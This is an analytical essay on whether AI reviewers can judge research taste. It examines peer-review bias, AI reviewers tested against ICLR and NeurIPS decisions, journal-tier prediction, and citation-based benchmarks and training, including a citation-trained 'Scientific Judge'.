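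Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided having to measure quality by giving every reviewer the same paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote the paper, and both also took part in the study. A finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review it and received 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. These reviewers then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or neither.

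| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the information was new, that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate.

In another part of the experiment, the invitation named an author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when they saw Smith's name, compared with 30.7% when they saw no name. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. His disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, although Smith's advantage remained.

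A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and this was one paper in one field. The effect may be small for less famous authors. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports only weak signs that an author's country or institution affects how reviewers judge abstracts.

In an older experiment that Tomkins and colleagues recount, Peters and Ceci gave twelve published papers invented authors at obscure, invented institutions and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. The journals recognized three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in the methods. These rejections could reflect noise rather than bias, because the experiment had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names. Judging by the NeurIPS experiments, quite a few of those would probably have been rejected too.

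NeurIPS and ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers, which should reduce this bias in their acceptance labels but may not remove it, because the names can often be guessed. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for the most prolific authors.

Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding authors' names increased disagreement between reviewers and reduced prestige bias less than one might hope. The extra disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers judged less well, because a shared preference for famous authors makes reviewers agree more, and hiding names removes that source of agreement. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, supports this reading. Single-blind and double-blind ratings predicted about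 equally well whether a submission was eventually published, so seeing the names did little to help reviewers pick better work. The two systems' top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%, partly because of noise.

### New ideas

A bias against new ideas would be a more serious problem for a test of research taste. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) looked for this bias in the evaluation of grant proposals, which reviewers have to judge before there are any results.

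A medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, producing 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical subject terms, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated what share of each proposal's pairs of terms had never appeared together in the PubMed database.

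In a straight-line fit, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The line is a crude summary, because a little novelty raised scores and the penalty fell largely on the most novel fifth of proposals. The estimate is based on only 689 of the scores, because the researchers had the necessary information about authors only for proposals from within the university.

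Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have been worse in other ways. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the subject, the author's publications and citations, and features such as the number of figures, and adding more controls didn't change the result. They still could not rule out that very novel research has worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores would reflect good judgement.

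Another of their findings is firmer, however, because they could randomise which reviewers scored which proposals. The reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores alone would have moved each one by an average of 32 places out of 150. Whether a proposal succeeds can therefore depend on how specialised its reviewers are, as well as on luck.

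By contrast, *Is novel research worth doing* examined peer review at 49 journals and found no strong link between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. In physics, reviewers somewhat preferred papers that combined novel and conventional elements. Reviewers may worry less about novelty once they can see a paper's results, but this is only a guess because the studies also cover different fields.

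### Why some disagreement is useful

Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove all the subjectivity from reviewing, because when committees make different mistakes, a kind of paper that one rejects can still be accepted by another. Suppose one committee in four would accept an unusual kind of paper. An author who tries three conferences then has a 58% chance of at least one acceptance if the committees judge independently, but no chance if they all share the majority's view.

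Such second chances are common. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other publication venues. The drawback is that weak papers get second chances too. A paper with a 15% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 39% chance of being accepted within three attempts.

Differences that the calibration model attributes to individual opinion are not necessarily errors. One reviewer may reasonably care most about rigour and another about originality. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring such qualities separately and having the programme committee agree on how to combine the scores. This would probably make decisions more consistent, but if the committee chose bad weights, the same mistake would affect every paper.

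The argument for subjectivity applies only to errors that vary between committees. If most reviewers mark down very novel work, submitting it elsewhere won't help much. AI reviewers could make this worse if several conferences relied on the same model, because a paper that it undervalued would be at a disadvantage at all of them.

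## AI reviewers compared with acceptance decisions and review scores

Researchers can easily test an AI reviewer against acceptance decisions. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews as well as the accepted papers, so researchers can run a model on old submissions and count how often it agrees with the conference. These studies are observational, so they show how closely a model's decisions match a committee's, but not which features of the papers lead the two to agree.

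### The Automated Reviewer

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that comes up with research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers, and the Automated Reviewer, which was built to grade its output. The reviewer gives o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the text of a paper and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The model writes five separate reviews, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a provisional decision. It then acts as area chair, reading all five and deciding whether to accept the paper.

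They tested it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, whose outcomes the model might have seen in training, and on 2025 papers, which postdate its training cutoff. For a human comparison, they measured how well one NeurIPS 2021 committee's decisions predicted the other's. They left out withdrawn papers, so their human figure is slightly below the 67% found when those papers are included.

| | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted |
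|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 17% | 45% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 17% | 52% |

Yamada and colleagues also compared accuracy on samples with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer scored 0.691 and the human committee scored 0.660. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer scored 0.660 and the committee scored 0.663. Neither difference between the two is statistically significant. Yamada and colleagues say the Automated Reviewer's drop after the cutoff may indicate contamination, but the drop is small enough that it could also be chance.

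The Automated Reviewer agrees with a committee about as often as another committee does, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. The second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. At its 2025 error rates, it would have recommended accepting about 60% of the NeurIPS 2021 papers, whereas the committees accepted about 27%.

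Yamada and colleagues also report that their AI reviewer had a significantly higher F1 score than the human committee, with 0.62 on the older papers and 0.67 on the newer ones against the committee's 0.49. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of accepted papers that the reviewer finds, and it rises when a sample contains more accepted papers. About 35% of the older ICLR papers and 44% of the newer ones were accepted, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 0.52 and 0.61, also better than the human committee. The F1 comparison is probably best ignored, because the committee reviewed a different pool of papers, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge.

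An AI reviewer's strictness depends heavily on its instructions. In a smaller test with single reviews, o4-mini accepted 45% of the rejected papers. When the prompt told it to reject if unsure, that fell to 18%, but the share of accepted papers it turned down rose from 15% to 41%. The opposite instruction made it accept 88% of the rejected papers. Two older models differed just as much without any such instruction. GPT-4o turned down 88% of the accepted papers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected ones.

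An AI reviewer's acceptance threshold also has to suit the venue. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored well enough with the human reviewers that the organisers would very probably have accepted it, had the team not withdrawn it as planned. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer placed all three below the threshold for a top conference. After the team adapted the prompt to a workshop, it placed one above the threshold, the same one that had scored well with the human reviewers. That is encouraging, but a random pick would have been right one time in three. Yamada and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers get better with newer models, which assumes that a reviewer tested on human papers works equally well on machine-written ones.

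### Newer models on ICLR 2026

Models from 2026 seem to separate accepted from rejected papers better. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested AIPR, a commercial system that scores manuscripts from 0 to 100, on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions: 150 rejected papers, 100 posters (ordinary acceptances) and 50 orals (accepted papers chosen for talks). Georgantas fixed the hypotheses before comparing any scores with the decisions. The models can't have memorised the decisions, because they came out in January 2026, after the models' stated training cutoff of August 2025.

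AIPR reached an AUC of 0.82 with GPT-5.4-mini and, on 100 of the papers, 0.87 with the larger GPT-5.4. Georgantas also gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 papers with a one-paragraph prompt asking how good each paper was, and this reached 0.80. The difference of 0.07 is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, so a result suggesting that the product adds little is easier to believe than a flattering one would be. AIPR was more consistent, though. Its score typically varied by 0.7 points when it graded the same paper again, compared with 2.8 for the short prompt.

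Orals make up a third of the accepted papers in this sample but only about 4% of all the papers ICLR accepted. The extra orals could have made the task easier, but the effect looks small. The AUC, estimated from the published counts, is roughly 0.79 for distinguishing posters from rejected papers and 0.84 for orals.

AIPR worked best on the papers it scored lowest. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the whole sample. Georgantas projects that this rejection rate would be 96% at ICLR's overall acceptance rate of 27.4%. But the sample leaves out withdrawn papers, and ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that received a decision. At that acceptance rate, the rejection rate would be about 93% for the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with 61% for papers picked at random.

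AIPR also gave high scores to some rejected papers. Many were competently written papers whose contribution the reviewers found too small, or papers with a flaw that the system could only have found by running an experiment or reworking a proof. AIPR's overall score is a weighted average in which novelty and applicability count most. But of the four parts that Georgantas could analyse, novelty was the worst at separating accepted from rejected papers, although the differences were modest. The system seems weakest at judging whether a contribution is large enough, which is close to research taste.

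Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on ICLR 2026 submissions. They describe a sample of 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers. Each model reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no web search. All three rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones.

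The study does not report AUCs, but they can be calculated from its test statistics. These statistics fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, rather than 200 and 100. With those smaller numbers, the AUC would be about 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human reviewers' average. The GPT-5.4 figure is very close to the 0.80 that Georgantas got from the same model with a short prompt. The comparison unfairly favors the human reviewers because the area chairs used their ratings to make the decisions.

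None of the three models gave orals a higher median rating than posters. The human reviewers' median rating rose from 4 for rejected papers to 5.3 for posters and 6.5 for orals. GPT-5.4 and Claude both had medians of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for posters and orals. Gemini's medians were higher, at 6, 8 and 8.

The models may still be able to recognise excellent work. Each model rated each paper once and could choose only from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, whereas averaging several human ratings gives a finer scale. The choice of orals was also the least repeatable decision in the NeurIPS experiment, so there may be little to predict. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez describe the result as a mismatch with the conference's categories, not as proof that the models miss scientific quality. AIPR gives finer scores, and 41% of the accepted papers in its highest-scoring band were orals, compared with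 27% in the other bands. This difference is suggestive but could easily be due to chance.

### Agreement with individual reviewers

An AI reviewer's scores can also be compared with human reviewers' scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had labelled as entirely machine-written. For 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score predicted the acceptance decision with an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score did so with an AUC of 0.710.

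This comparison probably favours the human scores. Only about a fifth of the reviews came from AI, so a typical paper would have had more human scores to average, making the human average less noisy. Reviewers who used AI to write their reviews may also have chosen weak models or written careless prompts, so these reviews may be worse than those from a careful experiment.

In a separate test on 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found that scores from their own AI reviewers correlated at 0.15 with human scores and at 0.49 with each other. The 0.15 is close to the correlation of 0.14 between human reviewers that Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) cite in *Review Arcade* for a subsample of the same study. The 0.49 is more worrying, because the AI reviewers seem to share tendencies that human reviewers lack.

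Hatzel, Steindl and Strich gave six models five prompts for reviewing 984 papers from the reviewing system for the main language-processing conferences. They compared the models' overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of the human reviewers. Averaged over the prompts, GPT-5.4's scores differed from the average human score by 0.76 points, compared with 0.68 if every paper had been given a 2.5.

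Correlations look better because they ignore whether a model is too harsh or too generous. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.25 on average and 0.38 with the best prompt, while scores from human reviewers of the same paper correlated with one another at 0.26. But Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score and chose the best prompt using the same papers they evaluated it on, and both choices inflate the models' correlations.

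### Polish, fashion and the cut-off

An AI reviewer may predict acceptance from features that merely correlate with it. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025.

Up to 2023, papers that were easier to read were slightly more likely to be accepted. In 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had made fluent English easy to produce, the pattern reversed and grew stronger, and accepted papers tended to have more difficult wording but shorter sentences. If the research had not changed in the same way, an AI reviewer trained on the older decisions would have learned a preference for readable papers that no longer holds.

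Papers that came with code or data had an acceptance rate of 44.0%, compared with 32.5% for the others. This doesn't show that adding code gets a paper accepted, because careful researchers may be more likely both to share their code and to do good work. Papers posted on the preprint site arXiv at or after submission did better than those posted earlier, but this is even harder to interpret because some authors may have waited for good reviews before posting.

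Jung and colleagues also link early submission to acceptance, but their numbers are weak evidence of an effect. Papers submitted at least a week before the deadline were accepted 44.0% of the time, compared with about 43% for those submitted at the last minute.

A model could also use length to guess which of two papers was accepted, without understanding either. In the sample that Hatzel and colleagues used, many accepted papers were close to the page limit, while rejected papers varied much more in length and were shorter on average. Hatzel and colleagues, like Baumann and colleagues, found that an AI reviewer's scores can rise without any improvement in the science.

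There is less evidence about a preference for fashionable topics. Reviewers in the ICLR data gave higher ratings for empirical novelty to papers with more recent references, which could reflect fashion or good knowledge of the field. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison of three models is a better check because it matched each oral with a poster and a rejected paper that had similar abstracts, so a model that simply rewarded popular topics would have gained little. All three models still distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, so topic alone is unlikely to explain their success. The matching doesn't rule out a preference for polish or for fashionable methods within a topic.

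Another problem is that papers near the acceptance cut-off can get opposite labels despite having nearly the same scores. ICLR accepted 32.7% of papers with an average score between 5 and 6. Part of the reason may be how authors respond to reviews, since papers with low and borderline scores did better when their authors replied faster and at greater length. A program given only the submission can't take those replies into account.

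Balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off applied to the AI reviewer's scores. AIPR's scores cluster around 70, so a pass mark of 60 would accept almost every paper and give a balanced accuracy of 51%. The short prompt reached 72% with the same pass mark, even though its AUC was lower.

### Predicting journal tiers

Conference reviewers see a finished paper, including its results. Gong and colleagues came closer to testing judgement before the results are known, by asking models to pick an article's journal tier from a pitch without its methods or results. In management research, they compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

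| Judge | Accuracy on management pitches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the eleven (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Models tuned on journal tiers | 55.0–59.2% |

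The majority votes exclude ties, so they cover only 89 of the 120 pitches for the editors and 103 for the junior researchers. GPT-5.5 later scored 27.1% in management and averaged 30.9% across eight social sciences, so newer models were not catching up, at least by May 2026.

The tuned models had received further training on 4,479 other management pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier. Even a model with four billion parameters beat the editors by a wide margin. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the management experts on the team had sorted the 19 journals into tiers themselves. The editors had to guess where the boundaries lay, while the tuned models had learned them from the labelled pitches.

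The general-purpose models mostly failed at placing the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. They did much better when Gong and colleagues gave them two pitches and asked which was better. GPT-5.2 picked the one from the higher tier 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. An untuned GPT-4.1, whose four-tier answers were no better than chance, got 76.0%. Tuning raised this to 84.3%, a far smaller gain than the gap in the table suggests. The editors had a similar problem. They barely agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which pitches were better.

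It is less clear whether the tuned models learned to recognise good research questions or the topics and theoretical style that leading journals tend to publish. Gong and colleagues argue against the second explanation by pointing out that the untuned models were close to chance, although they had probably been trained on plenty of text about journal prestige. This isn't convincing, because such text may teach a model which journals are prestigious without teaching it which features of a pitch indicate the journal, and the tuning examples could teach it those features.

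Other results from the study point in both directions:

- When the team cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. It can't have relied entirely on the wording. The tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it probably did rely on the wording to a large extent.
- A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. Some of what it learned lasted, but it put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier.
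- Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. If they had learned a general sense of a good question, it should have carried over better.

The tuned models most likely learned what each tier of journals in their field tends to publish, which overlaps with quality to the extent that editors choose well. Training on some journals and testing on others from the same tier would help separate learning publication patterns from learning quality, since a model that had only learned to recognise particular journals would do badly. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit the journals' biases, including any bias against novel work.

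The study's two human targets also diverge widely, since a model that copied the editors' majority verdicts exactly would have scored 41.6% against the journal tiers.

### Asking experts directly

Asking experts which idea they prefer keeps the journal from influencing their judgment. If they see only proposals, the results can't influence it either. The TASTE benchmark from Baig and colleagues works this way, and each label records one researcher's clear preference. The best model agreed with these labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

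When only one researcher provides each label, the label reflects that researcher's personal preferences. A majority vote reduces this problem. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), which covers taste across several domains, labels its pairs by the majority vote of expert raters. If three researchers each had an independent 77% chance of picking the better proposal, their majority would pick it 87% of the time. But voting does not remove preferences that the experts share, and it requires enough experts. In the management study, each pitch had about three expert ratings, and a quarter of the pitches ended in a tie.

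*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) scores 300 papers from six disciplines on a scale of 0 to 100, using publication records rather than expert preference. Citations make up 29.5% of the score and the journal's standing 15.3%. The rest comes from measures such as the novelty of a paper's concepts, the range of its references, and the size and international spread of its team. The team measure counts for 10.1%, which puts single-author papers, such as a mathematician's solo proof, at a disadvantage.

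Gao and colleagues set the weights by measuring how well each part predicted citations and journal standing in 998 quantum physics papers, then used the same weights for every discipline. So even the parts meant to capture originality count for more if they help predict citations or journal standing.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models, with and without tools that look up publication records. For Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models, the tools raised a 100-point measure of closeness to the labels from about 20–33 to 47–52. But the tools return the paper's citation count and journal name, both of which go into the label, so much of the improvement may come from looking up part of the answer. On the three parts closest to originality, the models' scores had almost no correlation with the labels, with or without the tools. Gao and colleagues plan to add expert ratings.

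## Citations as the target

Citation counts are easy to obtain. Databases hold them for millions of papers, including papers from fields that never publish their reviews, so researchers can use them to both train and test AI reviewers. But counts keep growing after publication, so which of two papers has more citations can depend on when researchers count them.

### How citations build up

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled the citation history of a single paper with three ingredients. Papers that already have many citations attract more, because they are more visible (preferential attachment). A paper's novelty fades as later work absorbs its ideas (ageing). Papers also differ in fitness, which is how strongly the research community responds to them. Together these give the number of citations a paper has t years after publication:

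c(t) = m × (exp[λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and m is the average length of a reference list, set at 30. The other three numbers vary from paper to paper.

- Fitness (λ) determines the final total. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the count approaches m(e^λ − 1), whatever the other two numbers are.
- Immediacy (μ) determines the timing. A paper takes roughly e^μ years to collect the bulk of its citations, so despite the name, a higher value means a slower paper.
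- Longevity (σ) determines how far the citations spread out over time.

Suppose Paper A improves a popular method and Paper B introduces an unfamiliar one. A has a fitness of 1 and a typical time (e^μ) of 2 years, while B has a fitness of 2 and a typical time of 8 years. Both have σ = 1. At year 2, Φ is 0.5 for A, which gives 30 × (e^0.5 − 1) = 19 citations, and 0.083 for B, which gives 30 × (e^0.166 − 1) = 5.

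| Years since publication | Citations of Paper A | Citations of Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 5 |
| 5 | 38 | 27 |
| 7 | 43 | 43 |
| 10 | 47 | 67 |
| Eventually | 52 | 192 |

An AI reviewer that preferred B would be wrong if the testers counted citations at year 2 and right if they waited until year 10.

Wang, Song and Barabási describe fitness as the community's response to a paper and estimate it by fitting the curve to the paper's citations. Fitness therefore includes anything that makes people cite the work, so it mixes latent quality (Q) with shared bias (B).

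Given five years of data on physics papers from the 1960s, the model predicted a range for each paper's citations at year 30, and 93.5% of the papers fell within their range. It can't predict a revival, such as the surge of citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs four decades after publication, when network science emerged.

*Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years. Each had at least ten citations within five years. The study sorted them into four groups by the shape of their citation histories. The slowest group made up only 8% of the papers, but about 60% of its members finished among the most cited tenth, so it supplied nearly half of that tenth. At year 2, its papers had about as many citations as the others. Even with ten years of data, a model's forecasts for this group were off by about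 40% on average.

Reia and Fontanari go too far in concluding that citation counts are not useful for evaluating papers. Part of their result is arithmetic. If ten citations at year 2 are half of one paper's eventual total but 7% of another's, the second paper must end up with far more. They also left out papers that started badly. Wang, Song and Barabási found that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers, but that the correlation breaks down for the most cited ones. Early counts are therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary papers but a poor guide to the exceptional ones, which a reviewer with good research taste should find.

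### Late recognition of novel work

Novel papers seem especially slow to gather citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 papers from 2001 across all scientific fields. They measured novelty by looking for pairs of journals in a paper's reference list that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs whose journals were usually cited alongside different journals. Only 11% of papers contained any new pair.

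Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up in the top 1% by citations, but their results also varied more. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, they were less likely to be among the top cited when judged on fewer than five years of citations, and their advantage became statistically significant only after at least nine years. That advantage came from citations in other fields. Within their own field, they were not significantly more likely to be highly cited.

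One example is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a slicing device inside an electron microscope to image brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, and nine of the 171 pairs they form were new, which put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty. It did not reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012, although other researchers now use the method to try to map the brain.

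The study may make novelty look slightly better than it is, because Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted a new pair only if another paper used it within the next three years. This excludes combinations that nobody took up, though they did test how much the choice mattered. The lag may also be shorter than nine years in machine learning, because research there moves quickly. Even so, a bias against novel work is bad for a test of research taste, because an AI reviewer would lose marks for recognising unusual work early.

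### Status, habit and machine-chosen references

Status can give a paper an early lead, which preferential attachment then enlarges. Wang, Song and Barabási compared papers of similar fitness from journals of very different standing. Papers in *Cell* had more citations than papers in *Physical Review B* two to four years after publication, but the totals had converged by year 20. Some convergence is expected because the fitness estimates come from the papers' citations, and the early lead may also reflect faster citing in biology than in physics. Even so, citation counts from the first few years seem to depend partly on where a paper appeared.

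Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Newborn to Impact*, warn that citation-forecasting programs use the venue as a shortcut. Papers at top venues have more citations on average, but individual papers vary widely. Top venues attract popular topics, well-known researchers and papers with open code, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the venue itself causes. Hiding the venue from an AI reviewer does not remove this problem, since the abstract still reveals the topic.

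Many citations also have little to do with influence. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) calls a citation accurate if the citing authors used the work. It describes a survey of 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations, which found that 54% of the cited works had little or no influence on them. Some of these citations are noise. Others reflect a shared bias, such as citing studies with statistically significant results more often than those without.

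Language models may be introducing a citation pattern of their own. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models write short reviews and position pieces about knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. For each piece, the model was given 30 papers chosen at random from a pool of 120 and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the venues and citation counts.

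The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of all citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. The most-cited papers were largely the same for models from different companies, and the models tended to choose work on core methods over applications. Eight human experts made the same kind of choice for 53 of the pieces, and the twelve papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random picks. One expert made most of these choices, so the human result is less certain than the models'.

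Rewording the abstracts barely changed the models' choices, so they were mostly responding to what the papers were about. But about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences came from the invented author names and years, mainly the names. If researchers let models choose their references, citation counts will increasingly reflect these preferences, and an AI reviewer could score well on citations just by having the same preferences. The experiment covers only one topic, though, and doesn't measure how many machine-chosen references end up in published papers.

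### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues trained an AI reviewer called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers has more citations.

1. They took 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date.
2. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Of the 720,341 pairs that remained, 83% were in physics.
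3. The model writes out its reasoning before it picks a paper. It makes eight attempts at each pair and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. For each attempt, the training program subtracts the average reward of the eight and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes the reasoning behind above-average attempts more likely and the rest less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

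If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then counts for +1.7 and each wrong one for −0.6. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

Matching by field and date removes two distortions, since older papers and papers in larger fields tend to have more citations. It doesn't remove the lag, because the newest training papers had been out for only about a year when the researchers collected the counts. At year 2, Papers A and B from the worked example would qualify as a training pair, and the label would favour A. At year 10, B would lead, but by just under 30% of its own count, so the pair would be excluded. The model could therefore wrongly learn to prefer A from this pair, but it could not learn to prefer B.

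The label noise can also be large. A pair with 20 and 12 citations passes both rules, but if each citation arrived independently, the gap of 8 would have a standard deviation of nearly 6. Preferential attachment would make the standard deviation larger.

The table gives the results for the judge with 30 billion parameters, using order-swap scoring.

| Target | Pairs | Before training | After training |
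|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 (main test) | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other, and at least twice as many. GPT-5.4, without any special training, scored 81.6%, or 11 fewer correct pairs per 1,000 than the trained judge. That difference could easily be chance, so the trained judge isn't clearly better than a strong general model. GPT-5.4 did better than the trained judge in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse in mathematics and physics. It may also have known how often some of these older papers had been cited.

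Memory can't explain the judge's improvement on the newest papers, because the untrained version came out at the end of July 2025, before they were published. On 194 pairs of papers published from September to December, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. But the judge is still predicting early attention, since the researchers counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old.

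### Quality or attention

Tong and colleagues interpret the results on ICLR scores and Altmetric as evidence that the judge learned something general about scientific value. It could also have learned what attracts attention, which would help with all of these targets.

The ICLR result is the best evidence that the judge has a sense of quality, because ICLR reviewers score submissions without the authors' names and before most citations arrive. The researchers also ran two checks on citation pairs. One used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, quarter and subfield. The other used 245 pairs in which a text-comparison model rated the two papers' titles and abstracts as similar. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across these checks and the two model sizes, so the judge didn't simply learn which laboratories or broad topics do well. It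 could still have learned which papers within a topic people find useful to cite, such as those that introduce a dataset or software.

The ICLR pairs were also very easy. The researchers used only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers, after removing papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, and the typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a 10-point scale. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table of easy pairs, an AI reviewer whose scores correlated with the reviewers' at only about 0.44 would reach 88% accuracy. Order-swap scoring makes the real test somewhat harder, but the high accuracy doesn't mean that the judge could rank ordinary submissions. Many papers in the bottom tenth probably have faults visible in the abstract.

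The Altmetric result fits the attention explanation better. Altmetric scores combine mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents, and Tong and colleagues say the scores measure attention rather than quality. The judge did almost as well on them as on ICLR scores. Widely discussed papers also tend to collect citations, so the citation and Altmetric labels probably agree for many pairs.

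A general sense of quality should also carry over to other fields. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points of accuracy in mathematics and 6.5 in physics when trained only on computer science, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 when trained on all fields. On biology preprints, even the fully trained judge improved by only 5.6 points, or nine pairs. Some of what it learned is general, but much of it is specific to each field.

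The attention explanation seems safer. It accounts for every result in the table, and it leaves room for quality, since good work also attracts attention. The prompt also asks which paper has more citations, and in one published example the judge's reasoning covers the breadth of the topic and "citation momentum". A better test would use pairs in which the better paper got less attention, such as a popular paper with poor reviews and an ignored one with good reviews. None of these test sets selects for such pairs.

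In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller version of the judge, with four billion parameters, a harder task. It had to rank new papers in three fast-moving areas of computer science, including papers with similar impact scores. These scores combined citations, influential citations, Altmetric scores and GitHub stars. General language models' rankings had a correlation below 0.25 with the impact scores, which would mean picking the higher-scoring of two random papers at most about 58% of the time. The judge was more consistent than these models but did much worse than the team's own program, also called FAME, which tracks where each topic is heading and had an average correlation above 0.5. However, FAME had learned from older papers' final impact scores, which a real forecaster would not have had at the time.

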